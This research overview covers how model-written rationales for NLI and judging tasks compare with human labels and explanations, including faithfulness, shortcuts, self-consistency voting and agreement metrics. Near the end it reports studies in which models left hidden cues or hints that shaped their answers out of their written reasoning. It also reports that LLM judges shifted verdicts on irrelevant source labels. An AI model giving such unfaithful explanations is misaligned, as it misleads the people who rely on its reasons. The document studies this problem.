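# Agreement between model-generated rationales and human labels under distribution shift

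## Rationales, human labels and distribution shift

A language model that classifies texts can also write a reason for each answer, called a rationale or explanation. Researchers compare both the answer and the rationale with those people give for the same text. Agreement on one does not guarantee agreement on the other, and either can fail on texts unlike those the model was trained on. Much of the work uses natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither, in which case the pair is neutral.

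*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) includes an example whose premise describes a child laughing in a yellow safety swing while a dark-haired woman stands behind her. The hypothesis is "A young mother is playing with her daughter in a swing." The human label is neutral, and the human explanation reads "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother." Suppose a model also answers "neutral" and writes "Nothing shows that the woman is the girl's mother." Its label matches the annotator's and its explanation is similar, but whether the two fully agree depends on how the model arrived at "neutral", which we cannot determine from its explanation alone.

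### Kinds of rationale and ways to produce them

The annotator's sentence is a free-text rationale, which is written in the annotator's own words and can include facts missing from the input. An extractive rationale is a selection of words from the input, perhaps "mother" and "daughter" in this case. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets, counts structured explanations as a third class. Selected words identify the relevant parts of the input but do not explain how they lead to the label. In an example from *LiTEx* (2025), two annotators highlighted "sweatshirt" and "tank top" in the same pair for different reasons. One meant that people do not usually wear the two together, and the other meant that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. *LiTEx* sorts such explanations into eight kinds of reasoning.

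A system can settle on the label and the rationale in different orders. Write x for the input, y for the label and z for the rationale. In the notation of Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the two basic orders are:

- **Label first:** the model draws y from p(y | x), then z from p(z | x, y).
- **Rationale first:** the model draws z from p(z | x), then y from p(y | x, z).

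In self-rationalization, one model produces both the label and the rationale, in either order. Alternatively, a separate explainer model receives the input and a finished label and writes a reason for that label.

Camburu's group tested small recurrent networks that produced either the label or the rationale first. The label-first model got 84.0% of test labels right, but when the group graded its explanations by hand, only 35% of those given with a correct label were correct. The best rationale-first model was about two points less accurate on labels, but its explanations were correct 64% of the time. The two models also differed in architecture and tuning. The rationale-first model had an attention mechanism (without it, 50% of explanations were correct), and the group had tuned the label-first model for label accuracy alone.

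In that rationale-first design, the label predictor saw only the explanation, so the explanation determined the label. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) raise two objections to this design in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*. The first is that a model can hardly write a rationale before it has settled, at least implicitly, on the label to explain. The second is that a good rationale often makes sense only alongside the input. On two versions of a commonsense question-answering dataset, predictors were about 6 and 12 points more accurate when given the question and a human rationale than when given the rationale alone. However, a predictor that sees the input can ignore the rationale.

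Rationales from a separate explainer have the weakest connection to the labeling decision. In *A Rose by Any Other Name*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024) prompted language models to list reasons for each of the three possible labels for the same pair, to estimate how a crowd's labels would spread. The method worked well for that purpose, but it also means that anyone can get a fluent argument for "entailment" on the swing pair by asking for one.

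### Four questions about one answer

Label agreement is whether the model's label matches the human one. A separate question is whether the rationale supports the model's own label. Reason agreement is how far the reasons in the rationale match those that people gave, and faithfulness is whether those reasons determined the output. Almost any combination of answers to these four questions can occur. The five responses to the swing pair below are invented, each with a stipulated cause.

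| Model's label and rationale | What determined the label | Label matches? | Supports its label? | Reasons match? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment: "She stands right behind the laughing girl, as a mother at play would." | The woman's position | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Neutral: "A woman behind a girl's swing must be her mother." | The word "mother" in the hypothesis | Yes | No | No | No |
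| Neutral: "The woman may not be young." | The word "mother" in the hypothesis | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Contradiction: "Nothing shows that the woman is the girl's mother." | The lack of evidence of kinship | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Neutral: "Nothing shows that the woman is the girl's mother." | The word "mother" in the hypothesis | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Real models have produced most of these patterns. One network in the 2018 study was given the premise that three young men in hoods were standing in a quiet street facing the camera. It wrongly predicted that this did not entail posing for a picture. Its rationale, that being in the middle of a street does not mean posing, was consistent with that label.

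*Self-Rationalization in the Wild* (Yang, Glockner and colleagues, 2025) contains an example of the opposite mismatch. The premise was that a man is performing a large jump, the hypothesis was that a person in a blue jacket is jumping onto a tall cement wall, and the dataset's label was "contradiction". A model gave the same label but wrote that a large jump does not imply a jump onto a tall wall, which is an argument for "neutral". All three human raters accepted this sentence as justifying "contradiction", perhaps because it is a sensible remark about the pair.

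A rationale can also give a bad reason for a correct label. In one example, the premise describes a doctor and her assistant looking through medical manuals, and the hypothesis describes a man eating a sandwich. One of Camburu's models correctly answered "contradiction" but explained that nobody can look and eat at the same time. The graders gave this explanation zero. They gave full marks to another model's explanation, "A man is not a woman", although the premise never states the assistant's sex.

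Differences among people further complicate reason agreement. *LiTEx* found more than one kind of reasoning behind the same label in 613 of 1,002 pairs, and *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found annotators who gave similar reasons for different labels. "The woman may not be young" is a good reason for "neutral", even though this annotator wrote a different one.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

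Raters who judge a rationale by reading it measure its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. The rationale in the last row of the table is plausible but unfaithful. "Hypotheses about mothers are usually neutral" would be a faithful rationale there, but few readers would find it convincing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls an explanation plausible if it is convincing support for the model's prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct.

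Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They worry that a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive reason that played no part in the prediction, may be worse off than a judge who sees no reason.

Researchers cannot observe a model's reasoning directly, so they rely on proxies. With an extractive rationale, they can delete the selected words and see whether the model's confidence falls, or keep only those words and see whether the prediction stays the same. Free-text rationales do not allow this, so a common test changes the input instead. If inserting "elderly" before "woman" in the swing premise flips the model's answer from "neutral" to "contradiction", a faithful rationale should mention her age. Critics reply that such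 a test checks only whether the model's outputs are consistent, not whether the same computation produced the answer and the rationale.

Self-rationalization does not remove the difficulty, because a large model trained to predict labels and imitate human rationales could learn to do both well without using shared information, as Wiegreffe and her co-authors point out. They added noise to the inputs of such models and found that labels and rationales tended to break down together. This is encouraging, but breaking down together is necessary for faithfulness and does not prove it. Six years later, Sun still describes validating faithfulness measures as an open problem, and reports that training a model to do better on one measure does not reliably improve its score on others. It is therefore much easier to show that a rationale is unfaithful than that it is faithful, and Jacovi and Goldberg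 recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

### Sources of labels and explanations

The Stanford NLI dataset (SNLI) contains about 570,000 premise-hypothesis pairs. *NILE* (2020) reports that the premises are image captions and that crowdworkers wrote three hypotheses for each, one per label. e-SNLI adds human explanations to these pairs. Annotators saw each pair with its label, highlighted the words that mattered and wrote a sentence using them. They were therefore justifying a label they had been given, as a separate explainer does.

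FEVER is a fact-checking dataset that pairs each claim with evidence from Wikipedia that supports it, refutes it or gives too little information to decide. e-FEVER adds explanations generated by the language model GPT-3, so agreement with these explanations does not measure agreement with people. Some of the explanations do not support the labels they accompany. Before using e-FEVER, Yang and colleagues removed about 14% of the training examples, including those whose explanation mentioned missing information even though the claim was labelled as supported or refuted.

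### Distribution shift and spurious correlations

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. Data from the training distribution are in-distribution, and the rest are out-of-distribution (OOD). Writing P for the frequency of inputs x and human labels y, three types matter here:

- **Covariate shift:** P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. A model trained on photo captions meets sentences from medical abstracts, and people judge them by the same rules as before.
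- **Label shift:** P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same. A third of the training pairs were neutral and nine in ten are now, but neutral pairs look as they always did.
- **A changed relation between input and label:** P(y | x) itself changes. New guidelines tell annotators to presume that an adult beside a playground swing is the child's parent, and the swing pair becomes an entailment.

The distinction affects what a fall in agreement means. Under covariate shift the human standard is unchanged, so the fall comes from the model's errors. After a change of guidelines, a model can interpret the swing pair as well as before and still lose both label agreement and reason agreement. Real test sets rarely isolate one type of shift. Yang's team assembled 19 OOD datasets that cover news, fiction, Wikipedia and scientific papers. Premises average 9 words in one dataset and 644 in another, and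 several datasets merge "neutral" and "contradiction" into a single label.

A spurious correlation, or shortcut, is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a reason for it, and may stop predicting it elsewhere. SNLI has many. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, searched its training set for words and other features with a statistically significant link to a label and found 3,496. For example, "nobody", "sleeping" and "cat" are linked to contradiction. The strongest link is between entailment and word overlap, where at least 80% of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise.

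Shortcuts can help a model predict labels, but they help less with explanations. A classifier given only the hypothesis, which therefore cannot be doing inference, gets 67% of SNLI's test labels right, compared with about a third for guessing. When Camburu and her co-authors had a network generate explanations from the hypothesis alone, they judged about 7 of the first 100 to be correct, while the same kind of network predicted 66 of the 100 labels correctly. The sample is small and the network was weak even by the standards of its time, so the size of the gap may not hold for current models, which write far better sentences.

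A shortcut doesn't lower accuracy on test data with the same patterns as the training data, so label agreement cannot reveal it. HANS is a test set built to defeat the word-overlap shortcut. Its 30,000 short pairs are made from templates, and the hypothesis reuses the premise's words whether or not it follows from the premise. A similar hypothesis for the swing scene is "A child is laughing behind a dark-haired woman," which uses only words from the premise but gets the scene backwards. People judge such pairs by the rules they would apply to SNLI, so HANS is a case of covariate shift for a reader of the whole text. For a model that uses only overlap, the relation between input and label has changed, because overlap no longer predicts the label. HANS has labels but no human explanations, so a good score is evidence only of label agreement.

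## Why the most probable explanation can end in a different label

A model that writes its rationale first could write many different rationales for the same input, and they need not all lead to the same label. The model's overall probability of a label is therefore a sum. For each rationale z, multiply the probability of writing it by the probability of giving label y after it, then add up the results:

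p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

In ordinary use nobody computes this sum. The model writes one rationale, usually a fairly probable one, and the user reads the label that follows it. That label can differ from the one with the highest total.

### A worked example

The question in the swing pair was whether a woman standing behind a laughing child must be a young mother playing with her daughter. Suppose a model can generate only four rationales for this pair, with the invented probabilities below. After the first rationale, it answers "entailment" with probability 0.9 and "neutral" with probability 0.1. After any of the other three, it answers "entailment" with probability 0.1 and "neutral" with probability 0.9.

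| Rationale | Probability | Part ending in entailment | Part ending in neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She stands right behind the laughing girl, as a mother at play would." | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| "Nothing shows that the woman is the girl's mother." | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| "The woman could be the girl's aunt." | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| "The woman may not be young." | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| **Total** | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

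The entailment rationale is twice as likely as any other, so a search for the most likely rationale returns it, and the label that follows is almost always "entailment". But "neutral" has the higher total probability across all rationales, 0.58 to 0.42.

In practice, models do not usually search for the most probable rationale either. A common method, greedy decoding, picks the most probable token (a word or piece of a word) at each step, which need not produce the most probable whole text. In a new example, suppose a rationale starts with "She" with probability 0.6 and with "Nothing" with probability 0.4. If the best continuation of "She" has probability 0.5, that whole sentence has probability 0.30. If "Nothing" has a continuation with probability 0.9, that sentence has probability 0.36, but greedy decoding misses it because it picks "She" first.

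A better search would not solve the problem. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) introduced an exact search for translation models. The usual approximate search missed the model's highest-scoring translation for more than half of the sentences, but the highest-scoring translation was often an empty string. One explanation, which *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) reviews, is that even the most probable text has so little probability that small estimation errors decide which text ranks highest.

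Once a model has written a rationale, its label probabilities depend on that rationale, 0.9 to 0.1 in the example, and no longer show its overall uncertainty. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured this narrowing in LLM judges, language models that rate texts in place of people. When GPT-4o scored responses from 1 to 9, the standard deviation of its score distribution averaged 0.10 of the scale without a written explanation and 0.04 after one. When the researchers used the mean of each score distribution, explanations also lowered agreement with the preferred responses in a benchmark, from 79.3% to 72.7% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B and by less than one percentage point for GPT-4o. However, small models that had to rank two responses directly usually did better with an explanation.

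### Why the model's total can differ from people's labels

Suppose 75 of 100 people call the swing pair neutral. The label with the highest total is also "neutral", but the model gives it a probability of 0.58 rather than 0.75. Computing the sum exactly would not remove this difference, because it comes from the probabilities being added. On another input, the same kind of error could give the wrong label the highest total.

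The difference arises partly because a language model's basic training raises the probability of what people wrote, which is not the same as what people would judge to be true or reasonable. Writers leave out much that is obvious, and they may mention a mother beside a swing more readily than a woman whose relation to the child is unknown. A rationale that assumes the woman is the mother can then be probable text even if most people would reject it as an argument.

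Training on human rationales brings the model closer to the task, but the label is still a small part of what it learns to predict. For a rationale of n tokens, the usual training loss is

−log p(z, y | x) = −Σ_t log p(z_t | x, z_1, …, z_(t−1)) − log p(y | x, z)

where t runs from 1 to n. The sum has n terms for the rationale, and the label often has only one. In a set of mathematics problems that *DICE* (2025) describes, there were about 135 rationale tokens for each answer token. At that ratio, suppose a change in the model halves the probability of the correct label, from 0.9 to 0.45. The loss rises by log 2, or about 0.69. The model can make up for this by raising the probability of each rationale token by only about 0.5%, which could come from slightly better phrasing.

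A model that fitted the data perfectly would get both the rationale and the label right, so the imbalance between them in the loss matters only because real models and datasets are limited. Some researchers have changed the loss to address it. *ToxiFrench* (2025), on detecting toxic comments in French, gradually increases the weight of the final label during training, and *Balanced Thinking* (2026) also weights the answer separately from the reasoning. Training on labels alone avoids the imbalance but does not teach the model to write rationales.

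The most probable explanation can also end in a different label because a model divides its probability among different wordings of the same answer. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) call this surface form competition in their paper of that name. In one of their examples, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which is a good answer but not an option. That leaves little for "whirlpool bath", so "puddle" can end up with a higher probability.

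*What Makes the Preferred Thinking Direction for LLMs in Multiple-choice Questions?* (2025) gives a simpler example. Asked what barks, a model assigns a probability of 0.3 to "dog", 0.3 to "puppy" and 0.4 to "cat". If the only options are "dog" and "cat", the model picks "cat", even though "dog" and "puppy" together have a probability of 0.6.

Holtzman's group corrected for this by dividing each answer's probability by its probability after a short prompt that leaves out the question:

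score(y) = p(y | x) / p(y | x_domain)

Here x_domain might be just "the answer is:". An answer scores well if the question makes it much more likely than x_domain alone does, so a rare wording is no longer at a disadvantage. With the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 56.0% to 64.3% on RTE, an entailment dataset. But accuracy fell from 73.5% to 63.3% on the easier part of ARC, another set of science questions.

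*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that the competition cannot change the answer if the total probability of all texts outside the options is smaller than the difference between the two leading options. The barking example fails this condition because 0.3 lies outside the options and the difference is only 0.1. A model that has learned to reply with one of three label names puts little probability elsewhere, so the competition is unlikely to change its choice of label.

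The model has no fixed list of rationales to choose from, so it can word the same point in several ways. In the worked example, "Nothing shows that the woman is the girl's mother" and "The woman could be the girl's aunt" make nearly the same point. Together they are as probable as the entailment rationale, but a search for the most probable text scores each one separately. This effect, called surface form competition, can also cause the most probable rationale to support a different label from the one with the highest total probability across rationales.

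### Sampling rationales and taking a vote

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed a simple way to estimate the sum. Their method, self-consistency, draws m rationales at random from the model, reads the label at the end of each and returns the commonest one:

ŷ = argmax_y Σ_i 1(y_i = y)

The sum runs over the m samples, and 1(y_i = y) is 1 if sample i ended in label y and 0 otherwise. In the worked example, a single sample ends in "neutral" 58% of the time. The majority label is "neutral" about 65% of the time with 5 samples, about 85% with 41 and about 95% with 101.

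In the original results, voting over 40 samples per question raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On the NLI dataset e-SNLI, PaLM got 85.8% of labels right when it answered without a rationale, 81.0% when it first wrote one by greedy decoding, and 88.4% with the vote. On RTE, the three figures were 84.8%, 79.1% and 86.3%. On both datasets, a single rationale lowered accuracy, while voting over many raised it above the level PaLM reached without rationales. But on the hardest part of ANLI, a collection of NLI pairs written to fool models, even one greedy rationale raised accuracy from 55.8% to 60.6%, and the vote raised it to 63.4%.

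The group also tried weighting each vote by the probability of the whole text, which lowered accuracy on GSM8K to 59.9%, not far above greedy decoding. Sampling already produces likely rationales more often, so this weighting counts their probability twice. In the worked example, it would put "entailment" back ahead, about 57% to 43%. Long texts also have lower probabilities than short ones, which probably contributed to the drop, since adjusting for length brought accuracy back to 74.1%.

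More recent tests have found smaller benefits, partly because stronger models leave fewer errors to correct. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) found that sampling 15 answers raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 98% to 99.6%. A smaller Gemini model gained 0.4 points from 20 samples on questions that require facts from several documents. The test was small, and a second model, rather than a plain vote, chose among the answers.

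Voting across sampled answers can also raise average accuracy while making a correct answer less likely on most questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples from each of two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for one model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the other, but it lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% and 65.7% of the questions, respectively. The averages still rose because a few questions gained as much as 70 points.

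These losses occur because a vote estimates the model's own probability for each label, not the share of people who choose it. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes self-consistency as a Monte Carlo estimate of p(y | x), meaning one made by random sampling. As the number of samples grows, the share of votes for each label approaches the model's probability. In the worked example, the share for "neutral" settles at 0.58, not at the 0.75 found among people. If the model's totals were reversed, with 0.42 for "neutral", one sample would agree with the majority of people 42% of the time, and a vote of 41 samples only about 15% of the time. Voting can correct an unrepresentative rationale, but it also makes the model's preferred label more likely to win, whether or not people prefer it too.

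How randomly the answers are sampled affects that preference. Li's group found that more random sampling made individual answers less accurate but often improved the result of a vote over many answers. The procedure still does not compare the model's answers with people's.

Reasoning can also make errors more uniform. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, which leaves the weights unchanged. The probability that two wrong answers to the same question were identical rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.59 to 0.77 for the larger model on a ten-option test. When wrong answers coincide, a vote is more likely to confirm them. But reasoning also made the models right more often. The share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell from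 37% to 14% on average, so voting helped about as much overall with reasoning as without, relative to the errors that remained.

Combining different models can do more, because it changes the distribution the votes are drawn from. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a majority vote across models raised agreement with individual human coders by an average of 0.07 on Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) pooled several models' judgments of how likely a conclusion was. The pooled judgments were closer to people's judgments than those of single models were, but not as close as people's judgments were to one another.

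Voting selects only a label, and the rationales that led to that label may be poor. PaLM's greedy rationale for one question included the false claim that Albany, Georgia is the most populous Albany in the United States. Two sampled rationales reached the correct answer, that Albany, New York is larger, but one of them used inaccurate population figures to support it. Someone who wants to show users a rationale along with the label still has to choose one, and the vote doesn't show which rationales are good.

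### Reasons written after the label

When a model generates the label first, the rationale cannot affect the label, and the rationale's probability depends on how well it fits that label. Even for "contradiction" on the swing pair, a capable model might write, "The woman is only standing there, so she is not playing with anyone."

*EVADE* (2025) compared models with human annotators on 500 NLI pairs. People had given explanations for an average of 1.76 of the three labels per pair, while the models, which were prompted to explain each label, tended to write explanations for all three. The models didn't necessarily consider every label correct, so the existence of a fluent explanation is little evidence for a label.

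People can also give reasons that don't match their original choice. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites psychological research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly changed.

A model given a label may write much the same rationale as it would have written without it. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) compared rationales that models wrote with and without being told the correct label, in a task about how persuasive images are. The two kinds were about 92% similar on average, according to automatic measures. The paper takes this to mean that supplying the label may matter little when the model would have chosen it anyway. A rationale written for a supplied label is most likely to mislead when the model would have chosen a different one.

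Generating the label before the rationale does not necessarily make the label less accurate. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) found that changing the order significantly affected GPT-4's accuracy on three datasets, mostly in favour of putting the label first, but did not significantly affect Gemini 1.5's. In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) found that models working with images and text had to be fairly large before they could reliably reason first. The objection to label-first generation is that the rationale cannot have contributed to the label, which limits what a reader can learn from it.

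A rationale written before the label can contribute to the choice of label, but it doesn't always do so. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) showed that models often relied on a hidden cue in the prompt and left it out of the reasoning they wrote before answering. A 2025 Anthropic study found that newer reasoning models also seldom mentioned hints that had clearly influenced their answers.

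### How source labels change a judge's verdict

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested whether a note saying where a text came from changes a model's judgment, though it should make no difference. Five small open models compared 1,000 pairs of summaries. In the main experiments, one language model had written both summaries in a pair, so they were similar in quality. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

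The texts were the same in every condition, and only the source labels changed. The blind condition had no labels. The "true" labels attributed candidate 1 to a language model and candidate 2 to an older summarizing program, although the second label was wrong for these pairs. The false labels swapped the two, and a placebo condition used official-looking badges that carried no information.

The researchers defined label-directed shift as the increase in the probability of the verdict that the label favours:

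LDS = max(0, P_labelled(favoured) − P_blind(favoured))

Candidate 1 is the favoured verdict under the true labels. If a judge chose candidate 1 in 47% of blind comparisons and 86% of labelled ones, the shift is 0.39.

The paper tested three prompts. The direct prompt asked the judge for a verdict and a short explanation. The second, called structured chain-of-thought, told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. As printed, these two prompts put the verdict before the explanation. The third, Proof-Before-Preference, made the judge write notes on each criterion with supporting quotations, then score the summaries using only those notes, and give a verdict last.

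The table shows how often each judge chose candidate 1, first without labels and then with the true labels, with the shift in brackets.

| Judge | Direct prompt | Structured chain-of-thought | Proof-Before-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 54% → 100% (0.46) | 10% → 68% (0.58) | 3% → 4% (0.005) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% → 86% (0.39) | 11% → 66% (0.55) | 4% → 4% (0.005) |
| Mistral-7B | 55% → 100% (0.45) | 21% → 92% (0.71) | 9% → 9% (0) |
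| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% → 75% (0.29) | 17% → 87% (0.70) | 6% → 7% (0.010) |
| Zephyr-7B | 51% → 100% (0.49) | 14% → 81% (0.66) | 5% → 5% (0.001) |

These shifts are calculated from the paper's verdict counts. The paper lists different values for two of them, 0.509 for Gemma under the direct prompt and 0.583 for Zephyr under structured chain-of-thought.

Structured chain-of-thought produced the larger shift for every judge, and the researchers conclude that it makes judges more susceptible to labels. Part of the difference comes from the starting points. Under the direct prompt, the judges never declared a tie, so they already chose candidate 1 about half the time and the shift could not be much above 0.5. With structured chain-of-thought, they called most blind pairs ties, so the shift could be larger. Once the labels appeared, four of the five judges still chose candidate 1 less often with structured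 chain-of-thought than with the direct prompt. Even so, asking for criteria did not protect the judges from the labels.

The effect of the labels is less clear. Under the direct prompt, swapping them moved all five judges towards candidate 1 again, although a simple preference for text marked as a language model's work should have moved their verdicts to candidate 2. The placebo badges also had large effects, raising Gemma's choice of candidate 1 from 54% to 96% and lowering Qwen's from 46% to 23%. The verdicts therefore depended on the presence of labels, but not consistently on their meaning. When both candidates were the same text, the judges called about 98% of pairs ties despite the labels, so the labels seem to affect verdicts only when the texts differ.

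The evidence about the explanations is more mixed. In cases where false labels left the verdict unchanged, the researchers checked whether the explanation's wording was closer to a description of the favoured source. It was closer in about 43% of cases for Mistral and 25% to 35% for Llama, but in at most about 10% for the other three models.

Proof-Before-Preference almost eliminated the shift in verdicts, mainly because the judges called 82% to 94% of pairs ties with or without labels. The two human checkers called a similar share ties. When the researchers showed false labels and then corrected them, 5% to 22% of verdicts changed, compared with 76% to 85% under the direct prompt. The paper reports no confidence intervals and covers only summaries and models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to today's much stronger judges. Proof-Before-Preference also changed several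 things at once, including the order, the demand for quotations and the scoring, and the experiments do not separate their effects.

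## What it means to agree with people who disagree

In the swing-pair example, 75 of 100 people chose "neutral". Suppose the other 25 chose "entailment". A model that answers "neutral" matches the majority, but it matches a randomly chosen person only 75% of the time. Two randomly chosen people match each other about 63% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). The model therefore agrees with people more than they agree with one another, although it never gives the answer that a quarter of them chose.

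A majority label of "neutral" could mean that all 100 people chose it, or only 51. Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, argues against assuming that there is always one true label and that any variation around it is noise. Some variation comes from mistakes and some from ambiguous texts or unclear instructions, and a majority label hides all of it.

### Agreement beyond chance

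Raw agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. When one label is very common, two annotators can agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is raw agreement, and P_e is the agreement we would expect if each annotator assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement below chance.

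Suppose a person and a model label 100 pairs and agree on 80. If each calls half of the pairs neutral, P_e is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is 0.6. If each calls 90 pairs neutral, P_e is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is −0.11. Raw agreement is 80% in both cases, but in the second case the two agree only on neutral pairs, because the ten pairs the person doesn't call neutral are all different from the model's ten.

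Researchers call this combination of high raw agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. For example, in *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, ratings of the form of summaries matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11. There were only 28 items, and when nearly all ratings fall in one category, a few changes can shift kappa substantially. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, therefore recommends confidence intervals and describes alternatives, such as Gwet's AC1, that are more stable when one label dominates. Fleiss' kappa extends kappa to several annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing labels.

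### Texts that divide people

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* tested whether models and people have trouble with the same texts. Three doctoral students and 13 language models labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, following the same written instructions. Each task was a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text concerned taxes. The students' alpha ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric.

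In the seven studies where the students agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and all the models except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. In the other seven, the students' average was 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44.

The researchers then took each student in turn as the reference and sorted the texts by whether the other two students agreed. In the more reliable studies, the models matched the reference label on about 89% of the texts where the other two agreed and 66% of those where they disagreed. In the less reliable studies, the figures were 81% and 65%. Some drop was to be expected, because when two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, even a careful annotator may have little better than even odds of matching a third.

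The models also disagreed with one another on the texts where the students were split, and this is more informative. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* measures this disagreement with 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answered "yes". The measure is 0 when all models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. In the more reliable studies, it averaged 0.075 on texts where the students were unanimous and 0.250 where they were split.

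Unclear instructions caused some of the disagreement. When the researchers wrote more detailed rules for one study, the students' alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several models reached 0.54 to 0.64 under the new rules, but two small ones did worse than before. The students, who also wrote the paper, had no training or discussion beforehand. A practised team might agree more, so the results do not show that models match expert coders.

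### Comparing whole distributions

If enough people label each text, researchers can compare the distribution of their labels with the model's. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the human distribution p from the model's distribution q:

D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_k p_k log₂(p_k / q_k)

It is zero when the two are identical, and infinite if the model gives no probability to a label that somebody chose. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids infinite values by comparing each distribution with their average, m:

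JSD(p, q) = ½ D_KL(p ‖ m) + ½ D_KL(q ‖ m)

With logarithms to base 2, the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) lies between 0 and 1. In the swing-pair example, 75% of people chose "neutral" and the model gave it a probability of 0.58, so the JSD is about 0.02. For a model that is certain of "neutral", the JSD is about 0.14. Both models choose the majority label, so label agreement cannot distinguish them.

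*EVADE* used this kind of comparison to check whether the labels that models can explain are the labels people choose. Its 500 pairs also belong to ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 crowdworkers labelled each pair. Since the models wrote explanations for almost every label, the researchers had the models score each explanation from 0 to 1 for how well it supported its label. They dropped a label if all its explanations scored below a threshold. As the threshold rose to about 0.8, the distribution of the remaining labels generally moved closer to the crowd's, especially for the larger models. Above that, it moved away again, probably because the filter also removed labels that people accept.

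The researchers also trained BERT, a small language model, on these labels and compared its predictions with the crowd's labels on other pairs. Three of the four explaining models had explained all three labels for every pair, so before filtering, their data gave each label a probability of one third. After this training, BERT's KL divergence from the crowd was 0.118, lower than the 0.170 after training on labels from four human experts. But its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on single labels, was 0.45, compared with 0.58 for the experts' labels. Spreading probability evenly can thus give a low divergence without capturing what people think about a particular pair. In the case with the lowest divergence that *EVADE* reports for BERT, filtering improved the divergence to 0.072 and the F1 score to 0.62.

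*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with emotion labels. The study used 2,000 Reddit comments, each labelled by three to five people with any of 27 emotions or "neutral". Four language models, with no training on the task, gave 40 answers per comment. The average JSD between models and people was 0.45 to 0.59. A small classifier trained on the same dataset reached 0.30, though its training data may have included some of these comments.

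The researchers also tested whether models are uncertain about the comments people disagree on. They measured the spread of each distribution by its entropy, H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log₂ p_k, which is zero when everyone gives the same answer. The rank correlation between the entropy of people's labels and the entropy of a model's answers was only 0.20 to 0.24 for the four language models, compared with 0.47 for the trained classifier. Qwen3-8B had the lowest JSD of the language models, but its correlation was similar to the others'. Inoshita and colleagues attribute its low JSD to a cautious tendency to answer "neutral", which avoided large errors.

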